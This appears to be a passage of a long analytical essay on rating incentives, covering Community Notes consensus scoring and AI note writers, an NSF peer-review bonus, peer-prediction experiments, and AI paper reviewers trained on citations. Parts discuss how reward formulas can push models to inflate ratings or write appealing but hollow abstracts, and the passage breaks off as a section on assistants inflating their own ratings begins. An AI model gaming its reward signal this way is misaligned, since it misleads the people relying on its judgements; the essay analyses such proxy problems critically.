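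### Conforming or rating more fairly?

Even if Rating Impact did cause the correlation to fall from 0.792 to 0.525, the change could be an improvement. If contributors set their politics aside and judged notes on their sources, viewpoint would also predict their ratings less well. The figure covers all 1,202 contributors together, so it can't show whether the minority gave in to the majority or both sides became fairer. The correlation could also fall without anyone changing how they judge notes, if contributors moved from divisive notes to bland ones. Most values of f·g would then be close to zero, and viewpoint would explain less of the variation in ratings.

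The shrinking minority fits conformity better than fairer rating, which should draw both camps towards the centre instead of moving people from one to the other. The rise in prediction error is harder to interpret. If contributors had simply begun to rate on merit, the helpfulness term i should have predicted their ratings well, and error need not have risen. Conformity doesn't obviously explain the rise either, because in the conformity model a contributor who gives equal weight to an honest opinion and an expected verdict, each equally noisy, produces ratings with half the random variation of an honest contributor's. The arrival of many new raters and notes, each with little history for the formula to use, seems at least as likely an explanation.

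Independent experts could settle this by checking a sample of disputed notes from both periods. The score improved minority contributors' ratings if they moved closer to the experts' judgements, but not if they moved only towards the majority's. Another test would compare contributors just below the minimum score for writing notes with those well above it. Those just below have the most to gain from a match, so they should conform more if Rating Impact causes conformity.

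The evidence so far makes conformity plausible and is a good reason to worry about consensus scoring on divisive questions, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from Rating Impact.

### Rewarding predictable raters instead

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose scoring contributors without reference to the verdict. They first fit X's formula as usual and calculate each contributor's errors, the differences between their actual and predicted ratings. They then refit the formula, weighting each contributor by 1/σ², where σ² is the contributor's average squared error. Someone whose ratings are typically 0.1 from the prediction gets a weight of 100, and someone who is typically 0.5 away gets a weight of 4.

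The prediction already accounts for a contributor's viewpoint and how generously they usually rate. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority is therefore easy to predict and keeps their influence, whereas under Rating Impact they would lose points. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the reweighted formula reduced the median error in the following week's predictions by 28% and the mean error by 6%. The reweighting seems to have helped with ratings that were already fairly predictable and done little for surprising ones.

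However, a predictable contributor isn't necessarily accurate. A contributor who approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other is very predictable, and would gain influence as a result. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes a self-consistency check for much the same reason. The proof that these weights are the best available assumes that contributors already report honestly. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the new rule would encourage honest reporting, but it would at least remove the direct reason to guess the verdict.

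### A verdict that keeps changing

Consensus scoring also needs a stable verdict. X recalculates a note's status as new ratings arrive, and Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes X had displayed (13,202 of 43,782) later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes about health or politics and notes on posts by influential users disappeared more often.

Displaying a note quickly attracts many new ratings. Contributors whose past ratings resemble the note writer's become more supportive, while those whose past ratings oppose the writer's become more negative. Chuai and colleagues estimate that this polarisation, especially the negative ratings, contributes substantially to notes disappearing.

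This affects Rating Impact because a contributor could agree with the first consensus on a note and still not match its later status. The contributor may not lose points, since a note that stops being Helpful can return to Needs More Ratings instead of becoming Not Helpful. But a score that depends on which week X checks the note's status is a poor measure of judgement.

People who rate a note after it appears also have no Rating Impact at stake, because the note already has a status. Their ratings can still change the final verdict, which X uses to score the earlier raters. These late ratings could be so partisan because Rating Impact no longer restrains the raters, or equally because a visible note attracts angrier people.

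### From ratings to AI note writers

These ratings now also shape AI systems that write notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes, having only humans rate them, and using the ratings to improve the models. X opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that by June 2026 one system, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and built the Community Writer.

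An AI writer first has to qualify. X checks its last 50 notes for working links and for abuse, then scores them with ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained to predict how contributors will rate a note and what status it will get. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that humans found Helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. ClaimOpinion is in effect a reward model, and its predictions replace a verdict that would take human raters hours or days to reach.

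Once admitted, the AI writer gets a daily quota based on its hit rate over the previous 14 days:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

X leaves notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict out of the hit rate. A writer with 15 Helpful notes, 5 Not Helpful and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500. This tenfold increase is a strong incentive to write only where raters are likely to agree.

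The Community Writer uses ratings at nearly every step. One model, trained on past notes, picks out posts likely to get a Helpful note. Two versions of SpaceXAI's language model Grok then draft notes, one of them trained on what contributors have found helpful. ClaimOpinion chooses the best draft from each, and further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, another model tracks the incoming ratings and deletes notes it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

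All this saves volunteers' time, and the writer's notes took up only 22% of ratings. But all of these models learn from contributors' verdicts. If contributors adjust their ratings towards the consensus they expect, the models learn to write for that consensus, and if divisive posts seldom get a Helpful note, the writer learns to avoid them. Deleting a note after four ratings also prevents later raters from moving it to Helpful. Miller and colleagues don't measure whether conformity among raters affects the AI notes, so this risk is unconfirmed.

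A note's status also depends on things other than its quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer and found that 13.1% of its notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes, even though the two sets had almost the same average helpfulness score. The AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. A system trained on status alone would therefore learn partly to submit notes quickly.

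Collaborative notes give an AI writer more detailed feedback. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how contributors rate an AI draft and can also suggest changes in their own words, which the system uses to revise it. A developer can learn what is wrong with a note from a suggestion such as "the second source is out of date", but not from a verdict of Not Helpful.

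Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. Contributors can evidently reach sound verdicts despite the incentive to conform. But the accuracy of displayed notes doesn't show how many accurate notes never won enough agreement to appear.

### Grant applicants who marked each other

In 2013 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned a trial with higher stakes for its raters. Applicants to one of its engineering programmes would review each other's proposals, and those whose rankings matched the group's would have a better chance of funding. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, analysed the rules before the trial took place.

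The NSF divided proposals into groups of 25 to 40. Each applicant had 30 days to review seven proposals and rank them, giving 6 points to the best and 0 to the worst. A proposal's score was the total points from its seven reviewers, divided by the maximum of 42. The NSF told reviewers to rank the proposals as they thought the group would, not by their own preferences.

The NSF then added a bonus to each applicant's own proposal:

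bonus = 2a × (Q_max − Q) / Q_max

Q is the total number of places by which the applicant's ranking of the proposals differed from the group's. Q_max is the value of Q for a completely reversed ranking, which is 24 for seven proposals. The variable a is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals, so a perfect match was worth about two places in the final list.

Naghizadeh and Liu describe how an excellent and honest reviewer could lose out. Number 25 proposals from 1 (worst) to 25 (best), and suppose that the NSF can fund the top four. Proposal 22 deserves funding and proposal 21 just misses. By chance, proposal 15 lands in six piles where everything else is weaker. Its six reviewers each have to give it 6 points, because it is the best they have seen. The seventh reviewer is applicant 22, who has a more mixed pile and ranks it correctly. With invented scores for the rest, the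 comparison might look like this:

| Proposal in applicant 22's pile | 23 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 22's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Group's rank | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Applicant 22 has made no mistakes, but Q is 8, so the bonus is only two-thirds of the maximum. If scores run from 0 to 1 across the 25 proposals, a is 0.04 and the bonus is 0.053. Suppose applicant 21 had an ordinary pile, matched the group exactly and earned the full 0.08. If reviewers gave proposal 22 a total of 36 points and proposal 21 a total of 35, the final scores are

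- Proposal 22: 36/42 + 0.053 = 0.910
- Proposal 21: 35/42 + 0.080 = 0.913

The weaker proposal gets funded. A draw this lopsided would be very rare, but less lopsided ones can still decide close contests. Over 100,000 simulated draws, the bonus changed a borderline proposal's chance of funding by about four percentage points. Proposal 22 still did better than proposal 21 on average.

Naghizadeh and Liu still favour the bonus, because reviewers who compete with the people they review have a reason to cheat. In their simulations, applicant 21 could improve their chance of funding by up to about 30 percentage points by reversing their ranking to hurt strong rivals. With the bonus, doing so lowered their chance by about eight points. The bonus did little to prevent favours between friends, though. Applicant 18 could raise applicant 20's chance by nearly 30 points by ranking that proposal first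 and reversing the rest, which lowered applicant 18's own chance by about 0.3 points.

Naghizadeh and Liu simulated honest reviewers who split into admirers and critics of a proposal. A strong proposal lost ground because it had little to gain from its admirers and much to lose from its critics. A mediocre one gained because a few enthusiastic reviews could lift it into contention. Reviewers of divisive proposals also lost part of their bonus because they disagreed with each other. NSF reviewers couldn't avoid these proposals the way Community Notes contributors can avoid divisive notes, so they could protect their bonus only by guessing what the other reviewers would say.

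These results come from simulated reviewers, most of whom ranked proposals accurately and honestly. The results show how the rules reward different behaviour, but not how real applicants would have behaved.

### When agreement goes with accuracy

In one experiment, raters who were paid for agreement did better work. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk to review three short texts. Two were poem extracts with spelling mistakes added, and the third was a jumble of random words. Reviewers rated each text from 0 to 2 for grammar, for clarity and for whether it could belong to a love poem. Five university teachers of English supplied the reference answers.

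Everyone earned 20 cents. One group of 50 could also earn up to 10 cents for agreeing with each other. Another was offered the same bonus and read a short message saying researchers had proved that honesty was the best way to earn it. The control group got neither the bonus offer nor the message.

| Group | Total error over nine ratings | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.56 | 196 seconds |
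| Agreement bonus | 3.94 | 179 seconds |
| Agreement bonus and message | 3.40 | 216 seconds |

The bonus alone reduced the error by 14%, which could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.064). The bonus and message together reduced it by 25%, which is much less likely to be chance (p = 0.002). The bonus alone didn't make raters work longer, but those who also read the message took more time than either of the other groups. Telling raters to be honest may therefore have mattered as much as paying them to agree, although Carvalho and colleagues didn't test the message without a bonus.

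People who agreed more with their group were also closer to the teachers' answers. The correlation between agreement and error was −0.72 in the control group, where nobody earned anything by agreeing, and about the same in the other two groups. This comes from the task, because agreement is a good proxy for accuracy when most people can see the right answer. For example, all 50 people who read the message gave the jumbled text the same clarity rating as the teachers.

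The mathematics behind the message shows where this breaks down. Carvalho and colleagues assume that raters begin with no idea which answer is more common, so each rater's own opinion is their only clue to everyone else's. In their model, the probability that another rater gives a particular answer is

(α + 1) / (total of the α's + 1)

for the answer that the rater privately favours, and the same without the + 1 on top for the others. Each α measures how common the rater expected an answer to be beforehand. With three answers and every α equal to 1, a rater who privately favours a 2 gives it a probability of 2/4 and the other two answers 1/4 each. Reporting the honest 2 is the best way to match someone else.

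Suppose the rater knows from experience that most people give a 0, so the α's for 0, 1 and 2 are 6, 1 and 1. After privately deciding on a 2, the rater still puts the probability of a 0 at 6/9 and of a 2 at only 2/9, so reporting a 0 instead of a 2 triples the chance of a match. A Community Notes contributor who has learned how disputed political notes usually end is in this position, and so are forecasters who are paid based on each other's forecasts before anyone knows the result.

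Carvalho and colleagues propose an alternative to paying raters for a match. When a rater gives a 2, for example, the payer works out what someone who honestly favoured a 2 would expect others to say, and pays the rater according to how accurate that expectation proves. Honest raters then have the highest expected pay, even when most people disagree with them. But the payer has to know the α's, and all raters have to share them. On Community Notes, the two camps may expect quite different answers to the same note, so X would have no single set of α's to use.

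## AI reviewers trained on later citations

Scientific journals and conferences can rely on their reviewers to agree on which papers are good, or they can wait to see which papers other researchers use, usually measured by citations (references from later papers). In 2026 two research teams described AI reviewers that learn from citations. Their developers must decide how many years of citations to wait for and whether citations are the right thing to predict.

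### The case for citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReviewGuard* that an AI reviewer trained to imitate human reviews inherits human reviewers' mistakes. They cite studies in which reviewers rejected papers that later became influential. In their own data, the correlation between reviewers' ratings and citations was only 0.18 among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers.

Reviewers also overlook errors. *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* (Thurner and Hanel, 2010) cites an experiment in which researchers sent a paper with eight deliberate errors to 420 reviewers. The reviewers found two errors on average, nobody found more than four, and 16% found none.

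Some reviewers may even have a reason to reject good work, since it competes with their own. Thurner and Hanel simulated 1,000 scientists who review each other's papers. When every referee was honest and competent, the accepted papers were about two standard deviations better than the average submission. Almost half of that advantage disappeared when 10% of referees rejected any paper better than their own usual work. The loss was about the same when 10% of referees decided at random instead. The simulation does not estimate how many real referees behave in either way.

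Citations come from many researchers who have had time to use a paper, whereas a review comes from two or three people who may have read it once. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore treat citations as the judgment of a whole research community. Databases already hold citation counts for millions of papers, so developers don't have to pay for labels, and for older papers they don't have to wait for citations to accumulate.

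### How ReviewGuard learns

ReviewGuard is based on Qwen2-7B, a fairly small open language model. Rasool and colleagues first trained it to write reviews like those on OpenReview, a website where conferences publish their reviews. They call the result the Expert model. They then trained the Expert model on accepted papers with known citation counts. For each paper, the model writes four reviews, each with a rating r from 1 to 10, and each rating earns a reward:

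R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − ĉ| + bonus

The target ĉ is the paper's citations divided by 5, up to a maximum of 10, so every paper with 50 or more citations has the same target. The model earns a 4-point bonus if it gives a rating of at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. The total reward is limited to between 1 and 14. Training then makes the model more likely to give the ratings that earned above-average rewards.

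### What the bonus does to uncertain papers

Suppose a paper will get either 10 citations or more than 150, and nothing in its text shows which. The table gives the reward for three possible ratings.

| Rating | 10 citations | Over 150, without bonus | Over 150, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 14 |

If p is the probability of success, a rating of 2 earns 10 − 9p on average. Without the bonus, a rating of 10 earns 1 + 9p, so the best rating changes from 2 to 10 when p passes 50%. With the bonus, a rating of 10 earns 1 + 13p, so the best rating changes when p passes 9/22, or about 41%.

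An AI reviewer therefore does best by giving a 10 to a paper with a 45% chance of success, even though the paper will probably fail. A 10 earns the reviewer 6.85 on average, compared with 5.95 for a 2.

The lower limit on rewards makes these ratings more extreme. Without it, a wrong 10 would earn a much lower reward than a wrong 7, and the best rating for a paper with a 41% to 50% chance of success would be 7. With the limit, both ratings earn 1 when the paper fails, so the reviewer has no reason to be cautious. Rasool and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't change the best rating, which is true when the number of citations is certain, but not in a case like this, where the paper could succeed or fail.

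The training algorithm can cancel the bonus, though, because it divides the differences between a paper's four rewards by their standard deviation. If two reviews rate a successful paper 2 and two rate it 10, a gap of 13 points then has the same effect as a gap of 9, and the switch returns to 50%. The bonus matters when the ratings are more varied. With ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8 for a successful paper, it raises the standardised reward for the 7 from 0.45 to 0.74. Rasool and colleagues don't report how the trained model rates papers whose prospects are uncertain, so the 41% follows from the reward formula and may not match ReviewGuard's behaviour.

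Favouring long shots makes sense when missing a success is worse than praising a failure. In the formula, rating a future success 2 instead of 10 loses 13 points, and rating a future failure 10 instead of 2 loses 9. An editor who agrees that the first mistake is about 1.4 times as bad should want the rating to switch from 2 to 10 when the chance of success reaches 41%. Rasool and colleagues suggest that editors use ReviewGuard to decide which papers deserve another look. In that case, a wrong 10 wastes a few hours of a reviewer's time, but a wrong 2 could mean losing an important paper, so it might be reasonable to switch at an even lower chance.

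The bonus does harm when places are limited. Suppose a journal has room for ten papers and receives ten with a 90% chance of success and ten with a 45% chance. If the bonus leads the AI reviewer to rate all twenty a 10, the journal can't tell them apart, and choosing at random yields 6.75 successes on average. Without the bonus, the weaker ten would get a 2 and the journal could expect nine successes. Penalizing the squared error would preserve more information, because the best rating would then rise steadily from 2 to 10 with a paper's chance of success.

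### ReviewGuard's results

Rasool and colleagues mainly tested ReviewGuard on papers that a conference had rejected and another conference or journal later published. They found 2,365 of these and focused on the 1,000 most cited. ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the papers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. ReviewGuard also gave ratings of 7 or higher to 10.2% of the high-impact papers, compared with 1.8% for the human reviewers.

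The second comparison depends heavily on how generously each rater scores papers. Rasool and colleagues divided the 1,000 papers into tenths by citation count, and ReviewGuard's average rating was higher than the reviewers' in every tenth. The table shows five of the tenths, with the target from the reward formula.

| Tenth | Average citations | Target | Reviewers | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
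| 1st | 214.0 | 10 | 5.32 | 6.48 |
| 3rd | 27.5 | 5.5 | 5.10 | 6.39 |
| 5th | 15.0 | 3.0 | 5.25 | 6.08 |
| 7th | 9.7 | 1.9 | 5.04 | 5.81 |
| 10th | 5.8 | 1.2 | 5.06 | 5.37 |

The "top 1,000" evidently includes many papers with about six citations. In the eight least-cited deciles, the human average was closer to the target than ReviewGuard's was. But ReviewGuard's ratings rose more for the well-cited papers than for the others, so generally higher ratings don't fully explain its results.

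More generous scoring alone could still produce the 10.2%. If human ratings of the high-impact papers follow a bell curve centered on 5.32, with 1.8% reaching 7, adding 0.66 points to every rating would raise the share reaching 7 to 10.2% without better identifying which papers deserve it.

The reviewers were also bound to do badly on this measure. The sample contains only papers that a conference had rejected, and conferences seldom reject papers with high ratings. A second panel of equally good reviewers would probably have rated these papers higher too, because the sample includes papers the first panel underrated and leaves out most of those it overrated. Authors may have improved their papers between rejection and publication, so a low rating could have been right for the version the reviewers read even if the published version did well.

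It isn't clear which papers count as high-impact. The main text defines them as the top 12% of the rejected papers, with at least 120 citations, while an appendix uses the top quarter. But the second tenth averages only 46.7 citations, so not many more than 100 of the 2,365 papers, or about 4%, can have reached 120. If the group has about 100 papers, the comparison is between roughly ten papers and two. Rasool and colleagues also list ten papers that ReviewGuard "rescued", and ReviewGuard rated seven of them below 7.

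### False approvals and fairer comparisons

To judge how well ReviewGuard selects papers, an editor would also need to know how many poorly cited papers it rated 7 or more, which Rasool and colleagues don't report. Suppose there are 1,000 rejected papers, 100 of them high-impact, and ReviewGuard flags ten of those 100. If it also flags 1% of the other 900, the editor has 19 papers to reconsider, and more than half are high-impact. If it flags 10% of the other 900, the editor has 100 papers to reconsider, and only ten are high-impact.

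Rasool and colleagues made one comparison that holds the approval rate equal. They ranked all 2,365 papers by ReviewGuard's ratings and again by the reviewers', then counted the citations that went to the top 40% of each list. The share of all citations was 13.6 percentage points higher for ReviewGuard's top 40%. Both groups contain the same number of papers, so a rater gains no advantage by being generous. This is the paper's best evidence that ReviewGuard can find well-cited work among rejections.

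The result may depend on few papers, though, since the 100 most-cited account for about half of all the citations. One of them, MMBench, a set of test questions for AI models that interpret images, has 1,618 citations, about 4% of the total.

Generous scoring doesn't affect the rank correlation either, since adding a point to every rating leaves the order unchanged. But Rasool and colleagues calculated it on papers they had selected for having many citations. On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation falls to 0.612, and they don't report one for human reviewers.

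The human figure of 0.492 is puzzling because a correlation that strong should separate the average ratings of the top and bottom tenths by well over one standard deviation, but they differ by only 0.26 points. The reviewers' true correlation may be lower than 0.492, which would make ReviewGuard's lead larger than reported.

Other figures conflict, which makes the paper hard to rely on. Rasool and colleagues report an average squared error of 10.41 for ReviewGuard on the 1,000 rejected papers. Under the definition in their appendix, which rescales citations to a range of 1 to 10, nearly all of these papers would score close to 1. ReviewGuard's average rating was about 6, so its average squared error should be above 20. They also report a correlation of 0.776 for ReviewGuard on well-cited accepted papers when comparing it with other AI systems, but another table lists 0.427 for what seem to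 be the same papers.

### Citations that had not arrived

The dates are also inconsistent. Rasool and colleagues say that they counted citations over the two years after publication, and that they collected them in December 2025 for test papers from 2024 and 2025. None of those papers was two years old by then. In their appendix, they instead give the test papers "at least 1–3 years", which is also impossible for papers submitted during 2025.

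Some of the citations probably went to drafts that the authors had posted online before or during review. Two of the paper's examples, both submitted to a 2025 conference, already had more than 200 citations each. Citations to a draft can be a fair sign of interest, but they aren't evidence of long-term impact. ReviewGuard is prompted to predict a paper's influence over the next five to ten years, but the test covers only the first year or two.

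The model may also have had information about how some papers were later received. In a sample review, it describes MMBench as already a standard in its field, which a reviewer reading a new submission couldn't know. Qwen2-7B's original training data may have mentioned MMBench's later success, or the model may have made up the claim and happened to be right.

The separation between training and test papers is also doubtful. Rasool and colleagues say that none of the 1,000 rejected test papers were in the Expert model's training data, but also that they trained it on 20,861 papers, the size of the whole dataset. According to their appendix, the citation training used the 5,567 accepted papers, and the test on accepted papers uses the 1,000 most-cited of these.

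### How much did citation training add?

The Expert model received no reward for predicting citations, but it still reached a correlation of 0.681 on the rejected papers, compared with the reviewers' 0.492. Citation training raised this to 0.776. On these figures, two-thirds of ReviewGuard's advantage over the reviewers came from learning to imitate them. This may be because a model trained on thousands of reviews learns what reviewers generally like, rather than the quirks of the few who read a particular paper.

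In a separate experiment on validation papers, the reward had a larger effect. The correlation was 0.279 without citation training and 0.461 with it. A simpler reward that only distinguished high from low citations produced 0.318. These versions share a model and a dataset, so the comparison avoids some of the problems with using rejected papers to judge human reviewers, but it shows only that training on citations helps to predict citations.

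The training prompt may also explain some of the generosity. It describes the paper as having "already been rejected once" and the model as known for spotting high-impact work that others missed. The papers in this stage had been accepted, and accepted papers tend to collect more citations, so the model could have learned that rejected papers do about as well as accepted ones.

### Scientific Judge

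Tong and colleagues use comparisons instead of ratings. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Like an annotator comparing two chatbot answers, it has to choose one, so it can't increase its reward by judging both favorably.

The 720,341 training pairs come from papers on arXiv, an online research archive. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, so a newer paper isn't ranked lower just because it has had less time to collect citations. The gap between the two must be at least eight citations and at least 30% of the better-cited paper's total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 does not, because the gap is only 20%. About 83% of the pairs are from physics.

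The tests present each pair to Scientific Judge twice, in opposite orders, and a prediction counts only if both answers are correct. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. The table gives results for the larger of the two main versions.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
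| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Conference reviewers' ratings | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The September to December papers appeared after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from, so its original training data can't have included anything about them. ReviewGuard lacks a test like this. Scientific Judge also improved on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs with closely matched topics, so it is less likely to be simply recognising prestigious authors or fashionable subjects.

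The 83.1% accuracy covers only easy pairs, in which the better-cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32 in computer science and physics or 12 in other fields. Tong and colleagues counted citations on 22 July 2026, so a paper from January 2025 had about 18 months to collect them and one from December had about seven. Scientific Judge is therefore good at telling which of two papers will collect many more citations in its first 7 to 18 months. Its accuracy could be considerably lower on close pairs or over ten years.

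General-purpose models score nearly as well as Scientific Judge without citation training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the papers published through 2024, 1.1 percentage points behind Scientific Judge, a gap that could be chance. The advantage of citation training is clearer in small models. The training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 58.1% to 77.3%.

Citation training also made the model better at predicting reviewers' ratings, so highly cited and highly rated papers seem to share many qualities. But the pairs of papers in this test came from the highest- and lowest-rated tenths of each year's submissions. Tong and colleagues had also removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, where an editor would most want another opinion.

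### Ideas without citations

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller Scientific Judge as a reward model to train another AI system, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a well-cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It produces eight proposals for each paper, and Scientific Judge compares all 28 pairs. A proposal that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 5/7.

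Tong and colleagues asked three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which of two proposals would get more citations, and took a majority vote. They couldn't use real citation counts because nobody had carried out the proposed studies. Even if researchers had done so, published the results and waited several years, the citations would have depended partly on how well they did the work.

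The larger Scientific Thinker's ideas won the vote against those of the same model before training in 81.5% of cases, and in 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period. But much of this improvement didn't require citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge without citation training as the reward model, the trained model's ideas still won in 73.0% and 70.5% of cases.

In a check on pairs of real papers, the majority of the three voting models picked the better-cited one 84.4% of the time. That supports the method for real papers, whose abstracts describe completed work. But Scientific Thinker can write an abstract for a method that wouldn't work. If its training rewards appealing abstracts, it may learn to make ideas sound important instead of finding better ones. The voting models might not detect this, since they also read only the title and abstract.

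Each step takes the training signal further from scientific value. Citations are a proxy for value, Scientific Judge predicts citations, and the three models' vote substitutes for seeing what would happen if someone did the research. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally and suggest carrying out some of them. Even a few dozen completed projects would give better evidence than another vote, if experts judged the results without knowing which model had proposed each project.

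### What citations leave out

A citation shows that a later author had a reason to mention a paper, such as building on its findings, using its dataset or criticising its method. MMBench has so many citations partly because researchers can use it to test their own models. That is valuable, but it doesn't make MMBench 20 times as valuable as a theory paper with 80 citations.

Citations are also a poor check on whether a paper is correct. Errors can take years to come to light, and researchers may cite a flawed paper in the meantime. Scientific Judge reads only titles and abstracts, so it can't check a proof or spot a missing control group. An editor who relied on it instead of human reviewers would lose some of the checks that reviewers perform, however imperfectly. Rasool and colleagues intend ReviewGuard to assist human reviewers, not replace them.

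Citation counts also leave out use outside research papers. *Technological impact of biomedical research*, a 2020 study of how patents cite scientific work, found that novel papers received their first patent citation sooner than other papers, which suggests that inventors can use new work before other scientists recognise it. Patent citations would still be a slow alternative, because clinical papers received their first one after an average of 10.5 years.

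Relying on predicted citations could also encourage researchers to chase citations, as Rasool and colleagues warn about their own system. Researchers who knew that a conference used such a model might choose fashionable topics or make bolder claims in their abstracts. If the conference's approval brought a paper more readers, and so more citations, the model's prediction would partly cause the citations that seemed to confirm it.

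### Novel work takes longer to win citations

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) followed 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. It counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave a higher score when the journals came from more distant areas. Only 11% of articles made any new combination. The study classed articles as "highly novel" if they scored in the top 1% of their field.

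After 14 years, highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field and year. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so the great majority still don't reach the top 1%. Citations to highly novel articles also varied more, as expected of riskier research.

In the first three years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, but from the fourth year they were more likely to be. Moderately novel articles took longer. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Wang and colleagues report that these articles were at a disadvantage over periods shorter than five years and gained a clear advantage only after at least nine.

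The unusual success of novel articles also came mainly from outside their own fields. Scientists in a field may be slow to accept an unfamiliar approach, or may need time to build on it. The journals a paper cites are only a rough guide to its novelty, since a paper can have an original idea and a conventional reference list. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who trains an AI judge on two years of citations.

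In an invented example, a conventional paper has 20 citations after two years and 60 after 14, while a novel paper has 8 and then 200. Training Scientific Judge on the two-year counts teaches it to prefer the conventional paper. The pair easily passes Tong and colleagues' filter, because the gap is 12 citations and 60% of the higher count. ReviewGuard's formula gives the novel paper a target of 1.6 after two years and 10 after 14.

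If papers that combine ideas in unusual ways tend to be cited less in their first two years, a judge trained on two-year citation counts learns to treat such combinations as a bad sign, and training it on more pairs won't correct this. An AI system that uses this judge as its reward model then learns to propose more conventional ideas. Scientific Thinker's starting papers could add to the effect, since they were 2025 papers that already had many citations.

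Short periods also favour "flashes in the pan", papers that attract attention at once and are soon forgotten. *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date* (2009) describes them as the opposite of papers with delayed recognition. In two years of data, a flash in the pan can look like the start of a lasting success. *Qualifying threshold of take off stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (2019) reports that mathematics and the social sciences take much longer to recognise work than biomedicine does. Comparing papers within a subfield, as Tong and colleagues do, largely corrects for differences between fields, but not for differences in how quickly papers in the same subfield are recognised.

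### How long should a developer wait?

Counting citations over short periods works well for some purposes. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that most studies found little difference between rankings based on short and long periods. In one analysis of British research in the life and physical sciences, citation totals after about one year correlated strongly with totals after about ten years. The review also cites findings that delayed recognition is too rare to affect citation statistics much.

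These findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues'. A university's total covers thousands of papers, so a few late successes hardly affect it. But a judge that evaluates papers one at a time with 83% accuracy could still get nearly all the late successes wrong. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) argues that rare cases of late recognition can still be important. ReviewGuard's stated purpose is to find valuable papers that reviewers overlooked, and errors on these cases matter more for that than for ranking universities.

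Scientific Judge's training papers run up to 2024, so the citation counts cover many years for older papers but only a year or two for the newest. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late and suggest modelling how citations change over time. They could also train only on papers at least ten years old. The judge would then learn which work lasted, but from research that came before many of today's methods and questions. In AI research, where methods change quickly, that might make it a worse judge of what matters now than one trained on two-year-old papers.

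Rasool and colleagues suggest using early signs such as downloads and social media attention. These measures help only if they predict later citations, and unusual papers may score low on them at first too.

A judge's foresight is also hard to test on old papers, because a language model has probably read about the famous ones and could succeed by remembering them. This could undermine, for example, a check of whether the judge more often misses novel papers among those from 2010 that had many citations by 2024. Tong and colleagues ruled out memory by testing on papers that appeared after their starting model's release, but those papers had less than a year of citations. A nine-year test that also rules out memory would require saving the judge's predictions for new papers now and checking them in 2035.

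## Shopping advice rated before and after the purchase

A developer who can't wait years for an outcome can simulate it. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what would happen if someone followed an AI assistant's advice, and the rater sees the result before judging the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* on assistants that recommend products, restaurants and online courses. They compared hindsight feedback, given after the rater sees the simulated result, with the foresight feedback that developers normally collect at the end of a conversation.

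### How an answer can inflate its own rating

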